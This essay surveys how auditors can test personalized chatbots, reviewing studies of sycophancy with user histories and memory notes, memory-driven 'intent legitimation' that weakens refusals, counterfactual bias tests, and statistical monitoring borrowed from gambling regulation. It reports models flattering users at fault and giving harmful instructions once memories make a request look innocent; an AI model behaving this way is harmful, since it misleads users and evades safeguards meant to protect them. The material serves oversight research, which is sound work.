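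The new questions described ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in all ten cases that the person had. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

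Every model answered under four conditions. In the first, it saw only the question. In the second, the question followed synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which were as long as a participant's history but contained nothing about any user. In the third, the question followed the participant's real history. In the fourth, the model received an instruction to personalize its answer and a memory profile, which is a summary of the participant extracted from the history. The table gives regression estimates of the changes in percentage points.

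| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize may matter more than the history. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversation had the larger effect, possibly because the model is poor at building profiles.

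GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study, showed no significant change in sycophancy when given either a real history or a profile, so chatbots don't necessarily become more sycophantic as they learn about their users. A provider could reasonably ask auditors to accept tests on blank accounts, but only after tests with real histories had shown that its model doesn't have this problem. The study had only 38 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, and GPT 5.1 took the user's side in 41% of its answers even without any context.

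The results from the synthetic conversations are harder to reconcile with this view. These conversations contained no personal details, but they still raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. Participants' gender and politics had no significant effect, and neither did how accurately the model could describe their personality. On this evidence, an auditor should test with long contexts but could find a good part of the sycophancy without using anyone's real history.

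In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies on US political topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the participant's history. Participants rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it did when the history let the model guess the participant's politics. Ratings rose by 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini with each additional point on a five-point scale of the guess's accuracy. Unrelated filler text can't reproduce that effect because it contains no clues to the participant's politics.

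The study also found that Llama 4 Scout responded to some long contexts with nonsense. These contexts, including 38% of the real histories, were excluded from the model's results. Excluding them was sensible in a study of sycophancy, but the failure would have been one of the main findings of a compliance audit, and no test on a blank account would have revealed it.

Agreeing with a user is often right, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model has failed. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases in which the user was at fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) dealt with it more generally in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study for Meta. They generated 3,298 messages, each tailored to one of 953 invented users, and labelled the claims in them by how well founded they were. They then sent the messages to 14 models under 13 conditions and counted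 an answer as a failure only if it went along with a claim that called for correction or qualification.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. In this study, the effect therefore came from the user's own details and not from extra text. The two studies disagree about unrelated text, and it is hard to say why because they used different models, filler and measures.

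Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the profile had less effect, adding only 3.87 points, when the technical conversation came between it and the message. An auditor who tests with profiles therefore has to put them where the product puts them. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed products fail. They also tailored each message to its user, so the two matched more closely than they usually would.

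### What stored memories change

Most products extract notes from a user's old conversations and retrieve a few when they seem relevant, rather than feeding the user's entire past into every answer. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this process causes errors of its own. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and moral choices, they had two language models simulate a conversation in which the user expresses a plausible misconception. Five models then answered the questions in this test set, called MIST, with no context, with the full conversation, or with only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

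The researchers measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. The results for GPT-5.2 follow.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0 caused the largest increase on moral choices while adding an average of only 47 tokens to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. An auditor who pasted old conversations into the developer interface would have seen only the low figures.

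Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to extraction, because the notes tend to keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. In a further comparison on moral choices, the rate with Mem0 was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when it had argued against it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. When the user's stated belief was right, context from the earlier conversation corrected 72–87% of the models' wrong answers on moral choices. Switching memory off would therefore remove a benefit as well as a risk, and an auditor needs tests that can detect both.

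Memory can also weaken a model's refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which harmless facts about a user make a harmful request look innocent. In one example, a model without memory refuses a dangerous request. When its memory contains accurate, untampered notes about the user's hiking trips, the model treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

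To measure this, the researchers used long, harmless conversation histories for ten invented users and harmful requests in eight categories, such as self-harm and financial crime. They tested five models, each without memory and with five different memory systems. The average rate of harmful answers rose with memory in all 25 combinations. The smallest relative increase was 15.8%, for GPT-4o mini with Mem0 (from 23.1% to 26.8%), and the largest was 243.7%, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent (from 9.0% to 30.9%).

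The increases were uneven in a way that resembles the invented 1% group. When Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme, such as depression or money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly in the categories related to that theme. In tests with harmful requests written to fit each user's life, one model's rate of harmful answers rose most for Deborah, an invented user who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant emotionally. It rose only slightly for Evan, whose conversations are about daily routines. An average over the ten users would hide this difference, and Deborah, who is at greatest risk of getting a harmful answer, is also the user it could hurt most.

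The models in that study are now old, the users are invented, and each test is a single request. But the researchers also tested a remedy, and its success makes their explanation more convincing. The system picked out memories that might make a request look legitimate and reminded the model not to use personal information as a justification. Across three memory systems with GPT-4o mini, this reduced harmful answers by an average of about 27%, roughly back to the level without memory.

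Checking that an assistant does its job well for people with long histories is a poor substitute for such tests. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary task success is almost useless for assessing memory. The researchers created 50 simulated users with 31 hidden facts each, such as skills, past events and preferences, and had assistants help them with tasks where these facts could come up. Assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks whether or not they had a memory. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the 1,550 facts from what the memory systems had stored. For three of the four systems, the average score was 0.61 to 0.62 out of 1 when they read the entire store, and 0.47 to 0.54 when they read only the five items that the system's own search returned.

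The experiment measures what is stored in memory, not whether answers are safe, but it matters for audits because a full export of someone's memories contains information the model may never receive. To explain a particular answer, an auditor needs a record of the notes the system retrieved for that answer.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Tests with whole histories can show that some users get worse answers, but histories differ from one another in hundreds of ways. An auditor who wants to know whether an attribute such as gender or race causes a difference needs a counterfactual test, which changes that attribute and keeps everything else the same. Paired tests for housing discrimination apply the same idea. Two trained testers with similar incomes and housing requirements, for example one Black and one white, separately ask the same agent about homes to rent and record what the agent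 offers them. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has sponsored national studies of this kind since the 1970s.

Tests for hiring discrimination can use made-up applicants. Eloundou and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT by replaying users' opening messages under different names, cite a well-known 2004 experiment as a precedent. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious applications. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received callbacks at a 50% higher rate than those with distinctly Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

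A single pair of testers proves little, because the two may get different treatment by chance. For example, someone may have rented the flat between their visits. Researchers can allow for this by counting the pairs in which the white tester did better and subtracting those in which the Black tester did. Tests of chatbots need the same correction, since a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes.

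Eloundou and colleagues built the correction into their measure. For each message, they generated answers for names associated with two groups, such as women and men. A grader then decided whether a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype, fitted the reverse of one, or did neither. The score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed pairs. Take the request for "ECE" projects, which can mean engineering or education. Let $p_M$ be the probability that a man gets engineering projects and $p_W$ the probability that a woman does. If the grader treats engineering for the man and education for the woman as a stereotype, the score is

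$$h = p_M(1-p_W) - p_W(1-p_M) = p_M - p_W.$$

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of the pairs will look stereotyped and another quarter will look reversed, so the score is zero. If they are 60% and 40%, the score is 36% − 16% = 20%, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

The researchers also had to correct the grader, a language model. When they told it which group had received each answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They got better results by hiding the groups and asking the grader which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

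This study, the first large counterfactual test on real chats, covered 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users, 66 common tasks, six models and 350 names. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare over random messages but much more common when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, so an average over tasks can hide a bad task, just as an average over users can hide a badly served group. The gender results are the most reliable, because the grader matched human ratings less well for race.

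Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. The tasks with high rates were largely the same in both cases. An outside auditor can imitate custom instructions through the developer interface but, according to Eloundou and colleagues, cannot perfectly simulate the memory feature there.

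The study replayed only opening messages, because what a user writes next depends on the first answer. Replaying a full conversation would require a simulated user to write new follow-ups, so the test would no longer be on real chats. The study therefore cannot detect biases that build up over a long conversation, or over months of use as the system accumulates memories of the user.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the results because only OpenAI holds the private ChatGPT messages, and no outside group appears to have repeated the study on them. However, OpenAI published the hidden instructions that pass a custom profile to the model, so other researchers can apply the method to public collections of chats.

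*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes counterbalanced experiments that don't need a model to grade the answers. They showed clear bias for and against demographic groups, and bias that largely favoured the user. The paper also uses the counterfactual test as a remedy. When a model had access to its own answer to the same question with the identifying details removed, its decisions became fairer and much less sycophantic, although some models sometimes overrode that answer in the user's favour.

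Names are also a limited way to represent a group. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time of the 2024 study, and people also reveal who they are through what they write about and how they write, which changing a stored name doesn't affect. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which concerns software that grades call-centre staff, compares swapping only the name with swapping the name and adding linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic employee. An auditor could do something similar with chatbot users, but this would change more than one thing at once.

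### Wanted differences, multiplying groups and private histories

The most basic objection is that people often want personalized answers, so a difference between users is not necessarily a fault. Ben is better off with an itinerary that suits him than with Ana's. Some differences are safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods for users whom the company knows or believes to be under 18. If a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old got identical answers about extreme dieting, the system would pass a naive counterfactual test but fail to protect the teenager.

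Supporters can reply that many of their tests count only answers that would be failures whoever received them, not every difference between answers. Jain and colleagues counted answers that missed the user's fault, and Guo and colleagues counted harmful answers. In these tests, the user's history only helps show where the failures occur. For counterfactual tests, the auditor needs a rule for which attributes may change which answers. The rule could, for instance, allow age to change advice about alcohol but prohibit a name from changing advice about careers.

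This reply works well for clear cases, but it leaves much to the judgment of whoever writes the rule. Eloundou and colleagues found generally low ratings for racial stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users would find that helpful and others insulting. Permitted differences also need testing. OpenAI's rules for teenagers apply to users whom it *predicts* to be under 18, so an auditor should check how often adults get the restricted version and teenagers the unrestricted one.

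Another objection is that attributes interact, so the number of groups grows quickly. Two genders, four races, five age bands, three languages and the presence or absence of a disability make 240 combinations. Certifying a failure rate of 0.1% for each would take about 2,995 clean outputs per group, or nearly 720,000 in total.

That is a serious problem for certification, but much less serious for finding badly served groups. If a group has a failure rate of 20%, 14 outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Screening all 240 groups this way would take 3,360 outputs, not many more than one ordinary certificate. Milder problems take more outputs to detect. The same chance of catching a 1% failure rate requires 299 outputs per group, or almost 72,000 altogether. Screening also cannot find a group that is not on the list. In the experiments on memory, the users at risk were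 people who had expressed a particular misconception or relied on the assistant in their grief, and demographic categories would not have identified them.

Attributes are also hard to separate inside a real history. If an auditor changes Ana's name to a man's but leaves her notes about being pregnant, the test uses a profile that hardly any real user would have. Swapping in a complete, coherent history avoids this, but then the auditor cannot tell which detail caused a difference. That matters a great deal for a rule against discrimination on a particular ground, but it may not matter for a rule about failure rates, since the auditor only has to show who gets the failures.

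Finally, real histories are private, and the most revealing ones contain what people would least like an auditor to read. Researchers have found partial solutions. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study consented in advance and could delete anything they did not want to share. Only six did, removing 14 queries in total. Eloundou and colleagues kept the messages inside OpenAI and had software do most of the reading. Users can also ask test questions from their own accounts and share only the answers, an approach that Jain and colleagues think may give the most realistic estimates. Auditors can use invented users instead of real ones if the invented histories are realistic enough.

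Tests run inside the provider are difficult for outsiders to check, and few users volunteer. If 1% of users belong to a badly served group and volunteers are a random sample, a study of 38 people has a 68% chance of including no one from that group. An auditor would need 299 volunteers for a 95% chance of including even one, and more to measure how often the system fails the group. Providers already hold that many histories, so a thorough audit of this kind will usually depend on their cooperation or on a law that requires it.

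## The case for continuous monitoring of live outputs

Even a test that uses hundreds of real histories describes a system only as it was on the days of the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its responses to people in distress. Both versions were called GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the earlier version met the company's standards 27% of the time and the updated one 92%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A certificate based on September tests would have been badly out of date a few weeks later, although in this case the product had improved.

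Updates can also cause unintended harm. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) further trained an open model, Llama 3 8B, on five sets of tasks meant to be unrelated to offensive language. Its output became more toxic on average. The most toxic of the five resulting models had been trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 trained to refuse fewer requests.

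A system's failure rate can also change because people start asking different questions. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of medical questions and 0.05% of everything else. If medical questions are 5% of its traffic, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If a flu epidemic doubles their share to 10%, the rate rises to about 0.25% without any change to the system.

Supporters of live monitoring conclude that a provider has to show compliance while people are using the system, as online gambling operators have had to do for years.

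### How regulators monitor online slot games

Britain's Gambling Commission has required online operators to monitor their games since September 2016 (*Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance*, 2021). Every game must also pass tests before release, but these can miss faults in design, coding or operation. The Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* tells operators that they cannot answer a fairness complaint just by pointing to the tests a game has passed, because "errors can evade testing".

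The tests before release include the random number generator, the component that decides each outcome. The Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario, or AGCO, requires a generator's outputs to be uniformly distributed, statistically independent and unpredictable. Testers can check for a uniform distribution with a chi-squared test. Suppose a virtual die rolled 6,000 times gives the six numbers 1,050, 980, 1,010, 960, 1,030 and 970 times. A tester compares each count *O* with the expected count *E* of 1,000:

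$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{2500+400+100+1600+900+900}{1000} = 6.4.$$

A fair die scores above 11.07 in only 5% of such tests, so this one passes. A die that rolled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 over and over would get a perfect score of zero, so the tester also has to check that the rolls are independent, for instance by counting how often each number follows each other number. A generator could pass both checks and still be predictable to a player who knew its starting state. The AGCO therefore also requires that nobody can feasibly calculate a software generator's future values from its past ones.

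Players' winnings depend on the prizes as well as the random numbers. Each slot game has a declared *return to player*, the share of all stakes that it should pay back in the long run. The game's designers calculate this figure from the rules, outside testers review it, and the operator shows it to players. In the Gambling Commission's example, a game with a declared return of 91.68% takes £1,200,000 in stakes and pays out £1,085,000, an actual return of 90.42%. The shortfall of 1.26 percentage points could be due to a fault or chance, and which is more likely depends on how much the prizes vary and how many games people have played.

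Let the prize in each game, as a multiple of the stake, have a mean μ of 0.9168 and a standard deviation σ of 5.6. The standard deviation is large because a few games pay a great deal and most pay little or nothing. If the games are independent and the stakes equal, the variance of the total over *n* games is *n*σ². The variance of the average is then σ²/*n*, and its standard deviation is σ/√*n*. Over many games the average follows a normal curve closely, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The tolerance is therefore

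$$\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \pm\frac{1.96 \times 5.6}{\sqrt{400{,}000}} = \pm 0.01735,$$

or about 1.74 percentage points for 400,000 games. The Commission's table gives 1.73546, and its text rounds this to 1.75, so the game may return anything from 89.93% to 93.43%. The actual return of 90.42% is acceptable. The tolerance narrows slowly, from 4.91 points at 50,000 games to 1.10 points at a million, because halving it takes four times as many games.

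A pass is also weaker evidence than it may look. If this game underpaid by one percentage point, its return after 400,000 games would have only about a 20% chance of falling outside the range. An 80% chance of catching the fault would take about 2.5 million games. Popular games can reach that number because many online casinos offer the same game, and the supplier usually holds the combined figures.

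### False alarms, rolling windows and separate checks

A game that works correctly falls outside a 95% range in about one measurement in 20. Over 12 separate monthly measurements, it has a 46% chance of falling outside the range at least once. Operators can choose a wider range, but the Commission says the confidence level should not exceed 99%, because wide tolerances hide faults. A single failed measurement leads to an investigation but does not prove that the game is faulty. The operator must notify the Commission if the investigation confirms an error.

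The Commission suggests a daily measurement covering the previous 30 days, so that months of good results do not hide a fault in a recent update. The operator can also run a 90-day window, which reacts more slowly but has a narrower tolerance. The Commission also suggests that repeated failures are better evidence of a fault than a single one. However, today's 30-day window shares 29 days with yesterday's, so one very large jackpot can keep a sound game outside its range for weeks. Five alarms on consecutive days are therefore much weaker evidence than five alarms from separate months.

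The Commission also warns operators against combining so much data that errors disappear. It has seen faults that existed only in the mobile version of a game, introduced when developers adapted an older version. Checks by stake matter for a similar reason, and the example above shows why. Stakes of £1,200,000 over 400,000 games average £3 a game, but this could mean 360,000 games at £1 and 40,000 at £21. For unequal stakes *s*, the number of equal-stake games that would give the same variation is

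$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum s_i\right)^2}{\sum s_i^2} = \frac{1{,}200{,}000^2}{18{,}000{,}000} = 80{,}000.$$

The correct tolerance is then 3.88 points. An operator who used 1.74 points would get false alarms in 38% of measurements of a sound game. Measuring each stake separately avoids this problem and also exposes a fault that affects only the £1 games, which account for just 30% of the money.

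Separate checks bring back the problem of false alarms. An operator who divides games by stake, channel and feature into 40 independent checks has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm each time the checks run, even if nothing is wrong. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a tolerance of about 3.23 standard deviations per check, which is wider than the Commission's guidance permits. Operators therefore have to investigate some false alarms.

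### What slot games have and chatbots lack

This method works because the operator knows what distribution the results should have and because rules govern how the machine works. In Ontario, someone outside the development team must review the source code of every new control program and confirm that only the random number, or the player's skill in games that involve it, determines the outcome. Under a draft standard for online gaming systems from Gaming Laboratories International, a company that tests gambling equipment, the laboratory also gets the source code, and compiling it must produce exactly the program that the supplier submitted, unless the regulator says otherwise (GLI, 2026). Ontario's machines must also be able to identify their critical software by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, so an inspector can establish which version is running.

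The AGCO also forbids anything from influencing the random source, including the size of a player's bets and their history of play. A machine may not change how it works because it has recently paid out too much or too little. In the notation used for chatbots, *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*, *v*) is the same for every user context *u*. An operator can therefore combine results from a million players to describe the odds for the next one.

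A personalized chatbot has none of this by default. Its answers are supposed to depend on the user's history, so an average over all users may not predict Ben's next answer well. Reviewers cannot trace an answer through the model's weights as they can trace a prize through a game's code. Users see the model's name but not a hash identifying the exact version. Reviewers can read the amount of a prize from a database, but they need a grader to recognise a bad answer.

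A regulator could fill one of these gaps by making providers declare a failure rate. The same formula would then apply, with σ = √(*R*(1−*R*)) for a declared rate *R*. At a declared rate of 0.1%, a million graded outputs should contain 1,000 failures, give or take 62. But developers can only estimate a chatbot's failure rate by testing, unlike a game's return, which its designers can calculate from the rules. Errors in that testing would carry over into the declared rate.

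### Comparing the current version with a baseline

An auditor without a declared distribution can use an earlier version of the system as a baseline and test whether the current version behaves differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text a system returns. The auditor sends the same set of prompts to both versions, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are. Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If *k* is this number, *P* the baseline and *Q* the current version, the distance between them is

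$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

Suppose two answers from March match in 12 positions on average, two answers from May match in 14, and an answer from March matches one from May in 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the versions were identical, the three averages would differ only by chance, and the distance would be close to zero.

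To test whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered in known ways, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Some models stored their weights with fewer digits, which makes them cheaper to run, and others added a hidden statistical watermark to their text. The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. It caught the smallest loss of precision in the weights much less often. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through the training data, even when that data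 was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the baseline. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services returned outputs with a different distribution from the original model's. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed changes that could affect outputs. One of the two was Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

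The test costs little to run and is sensitive, but it detects changes of any kind. On programming tasks, the measured distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. The test would probably have flagged the October 2025 update to GPT-5 because the update changed so many answers, but it would have flagged an equally large change for the worse in the same way. An auditor can compare graded results instead of characters, which makes a flagged change easier to interpret but makes the test less sensitive to other changes.

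Newer methods need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues in which the auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and typically generates 100 answers to a prompt. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR*'s own method uses a shared random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, so a correct service should produce nearly the same text as the trusted copy. Both methods suit someone renting an open model from another company, but they are of little use to an outsider auditing ChatGPT, who has no trusted copy.

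### Checking at any time without extra false alarms

The two-sample test has a fixed sample size, but an auditor who watches a live system will want to check the results as they arrive. Repeated checks raise an ordinary test's chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, which rises to about 25% after 20 batches. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

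Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot fails users in group B more often than users in group A. She starts with £1. In each round she bets on one graded output from each group, where *Y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and her money is multiplied by

$$S = 1 + \lambda\,(Y_B - Y_A).$$

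With λ = 0.5, she gains 50% if only the output for B is a failure, loses 50% if only the output for A is, and otherwise keeps what she has. If both groups have the same failure rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so she has no expected profit however she chooses λ in advance. By Ville's inequality, the chance of her money *ever* reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her total after every bet, stop whenever she likes, and declare the system unfair if she reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

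If the system is unfair, her money tends to grow. With failure rates of 10% for A and 30% for B, it grows by about 6% a round and reaches £20 after roughly 50 rounds. Chugg and colleagues have the auditor adjust λ before each round using only the earlier results, so she doesn't need to know in advance how large the difference is or which group is worse off. They tested the method on credit, census and insurance data, and it still worked when the model was retrained partway through.

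Auditing for rare failures takes far longer. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the audit needs about 17,600 pairs of outputs even with the best choice of λ. That would take about a month at the limit of 1,200 queries a day that Wang, Baumann and colleagues set themselves. A large provider logs that many outputs almost immediately, and its main work would be grading them.

Richter and colleagues use the same idea to compare a certified version of a model with the current one. Their test sends each new prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from the earlier scores how to tell the versions apart and places the next bet. If the certified version's answer scores *b* and the current one's scores *b′*, the auditor's money is multiplied by

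$$S = \frac{1 + \varphi(b) - \varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. Dividing by *e*^ε reduces the return on every bet, so a difference smaller than the tolerance does not earn enough to offset the reduction. The auditor raises the alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount.

To try the test with no tolerance, the researchers removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten altered versions of each. The test flagged the least-changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The researchers then set the tolerance to the amount of change produced by different settings for choosing words. With 4,000 prompts, the test always flagged all five models that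 had been trained further on supposedly unrelated tasks.

The same test also raised the alarm in nearly every run, after only 100 prompts, when a better translator replaced Llama 3. A provider might want to know about the improvement, but a regulator probably would not want to suspend a product for it. The auditor can easily avoid this problem by betting only that the *new* version has the higher failure rate. An improvement then loses her money and can set off the alarm only by chance.

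Richter and colleagues note that their test could miss a change confined to a few situations, such as one set off by a hidden trigger, and that nobody has a reliable scoring program for behaviour such as deception. The auditor also needs either the certified version to keep running or a large store of its answers, but providers eventually retire old models. If the auditor compares each new version only with the previous one, small changes that are each within the tolerance can add up to a large one.

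All three studies used existing datasets or prompts that researchers chose, so none measured the answers that a chatbot's real users received. The advantage of fixed prompts is that any change in the results must come from the system and not from its users. Live outputs reflect both kinds of change, so an alarm based on them could be due to a system update or to a flu epidemic that changes what users ask. A provider could tell the two apart by sending a sample of today's requests, with the users' contexts, to both the old and new versions of the system.

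### What providers have published from live traffic

OpenAI published the best-known measurements of this kind in October 2025. It used automated systems to look for conversations in which users showed signs of serious distress, and estimated how much less often the updated GPT-5 gave answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The last column gives results from separate tests on difficult conversations.

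| Signs in the conversation | Users per week | Messages | Fall in substandard answers, live traffic | Answers meeting the standard, difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 50% → 97% |

The first row's live-traffic figure covers difficult conversations about mental health generally, and the second row's share of messages includes those with implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares of users had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35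 million would have had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The figures show that a provider can measure rare and sensitive events across a live service, but they would not be enough for an auditor. The first two columns of percentages describe users, not failures. The live-traffic results give only the relative fall in the failure rate, and a 65% fall could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. The difficult tests give absolute rates, but OpenAI warns that these do not represent ordinary traffic because it chose conversations likely to go wrong.

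The measurements are also fragile, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other messages. Among 10,000 messages, it will flag about one real case and ten false ones. If an update raises the false-positive rate to 0.11%, the detector will flag about one more message, the same increase as if real cases had doubled. Clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also says future figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. This is a serious problem for live monitoring, which aims to compare one month with the next. A provider could solve it by running the old and new methods side by side for a while.

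OpenAI's later updates did not continue the series. The February 2026 update gives no new estimates of how common these conversations are. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, reports that safe answers improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. These results come from internal tests designed to resemble dangerous situations, so they do not show how often such situations went badly for real users.

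The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms, takes part in monitoring as firms put AI systems into use, through a programme called AI Live Testing. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* set out three phases. The firm and the FCA first discuss the system and its risks. They then examine the firm's plans for testing and monitoring, including its safeguards. Finally, the firm monitors the system with real customers against the agreed risks and measures, and both sides assess the findings. Advai, a London company, provides technical advice.

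The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. FCA (2026) announced the second group in April. Its eight firms include Barclays, Experian and UBS, and their uses of AI include investment support, credit information and payments made by AI agents. Testing was due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

Monitoring under the FCA's AI Live Testing programme comes closer to showing compliance in use than a test before release does, because the firm and the regulator agree in advance on what to measure. But the programme's terms of reference exclude auditing and technical certification, and the FCA has not yet published results showing whether the monitoring catches faults. The Consumer Duty, the UK's main standard for the treatment of retail financial customers, already requires wider monitoring. Firms have to check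 whether customers get good outcomes in practice, as the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) explains. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from AI Live Testing. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) expects the FCA to scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely and advises them to have evidence ready that they meet its expectations.

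### Harm before detection, privacy and control of the logs

A monitor can only raise an alarm after something has gone wrong. If a slot game underpays, the operator can use its record of every bet to repay the players. But nobody can undo the harm if a chatbot encourages a suicide. By February 2026, a California court had combined lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' mental health into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

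The number of failures that reach users before monitoring detects a bad update depends on how the provider releases it. Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day, 0.1% of which are failures. The provider grades a random sample of 10,000 outputs daily, which contains ten failures on average, and raises an alarm if it finds 17 or more. If an update doubles the failure rate, there is nearly an 80% chance of an alarm on the first day, but by then users will have received about 10,000 additional failures. If the provider first releases the update to 1% of traffic and takes the whole sample from that traffic, the chance of an alarm is the same, but users receive only about 100 additional failures.

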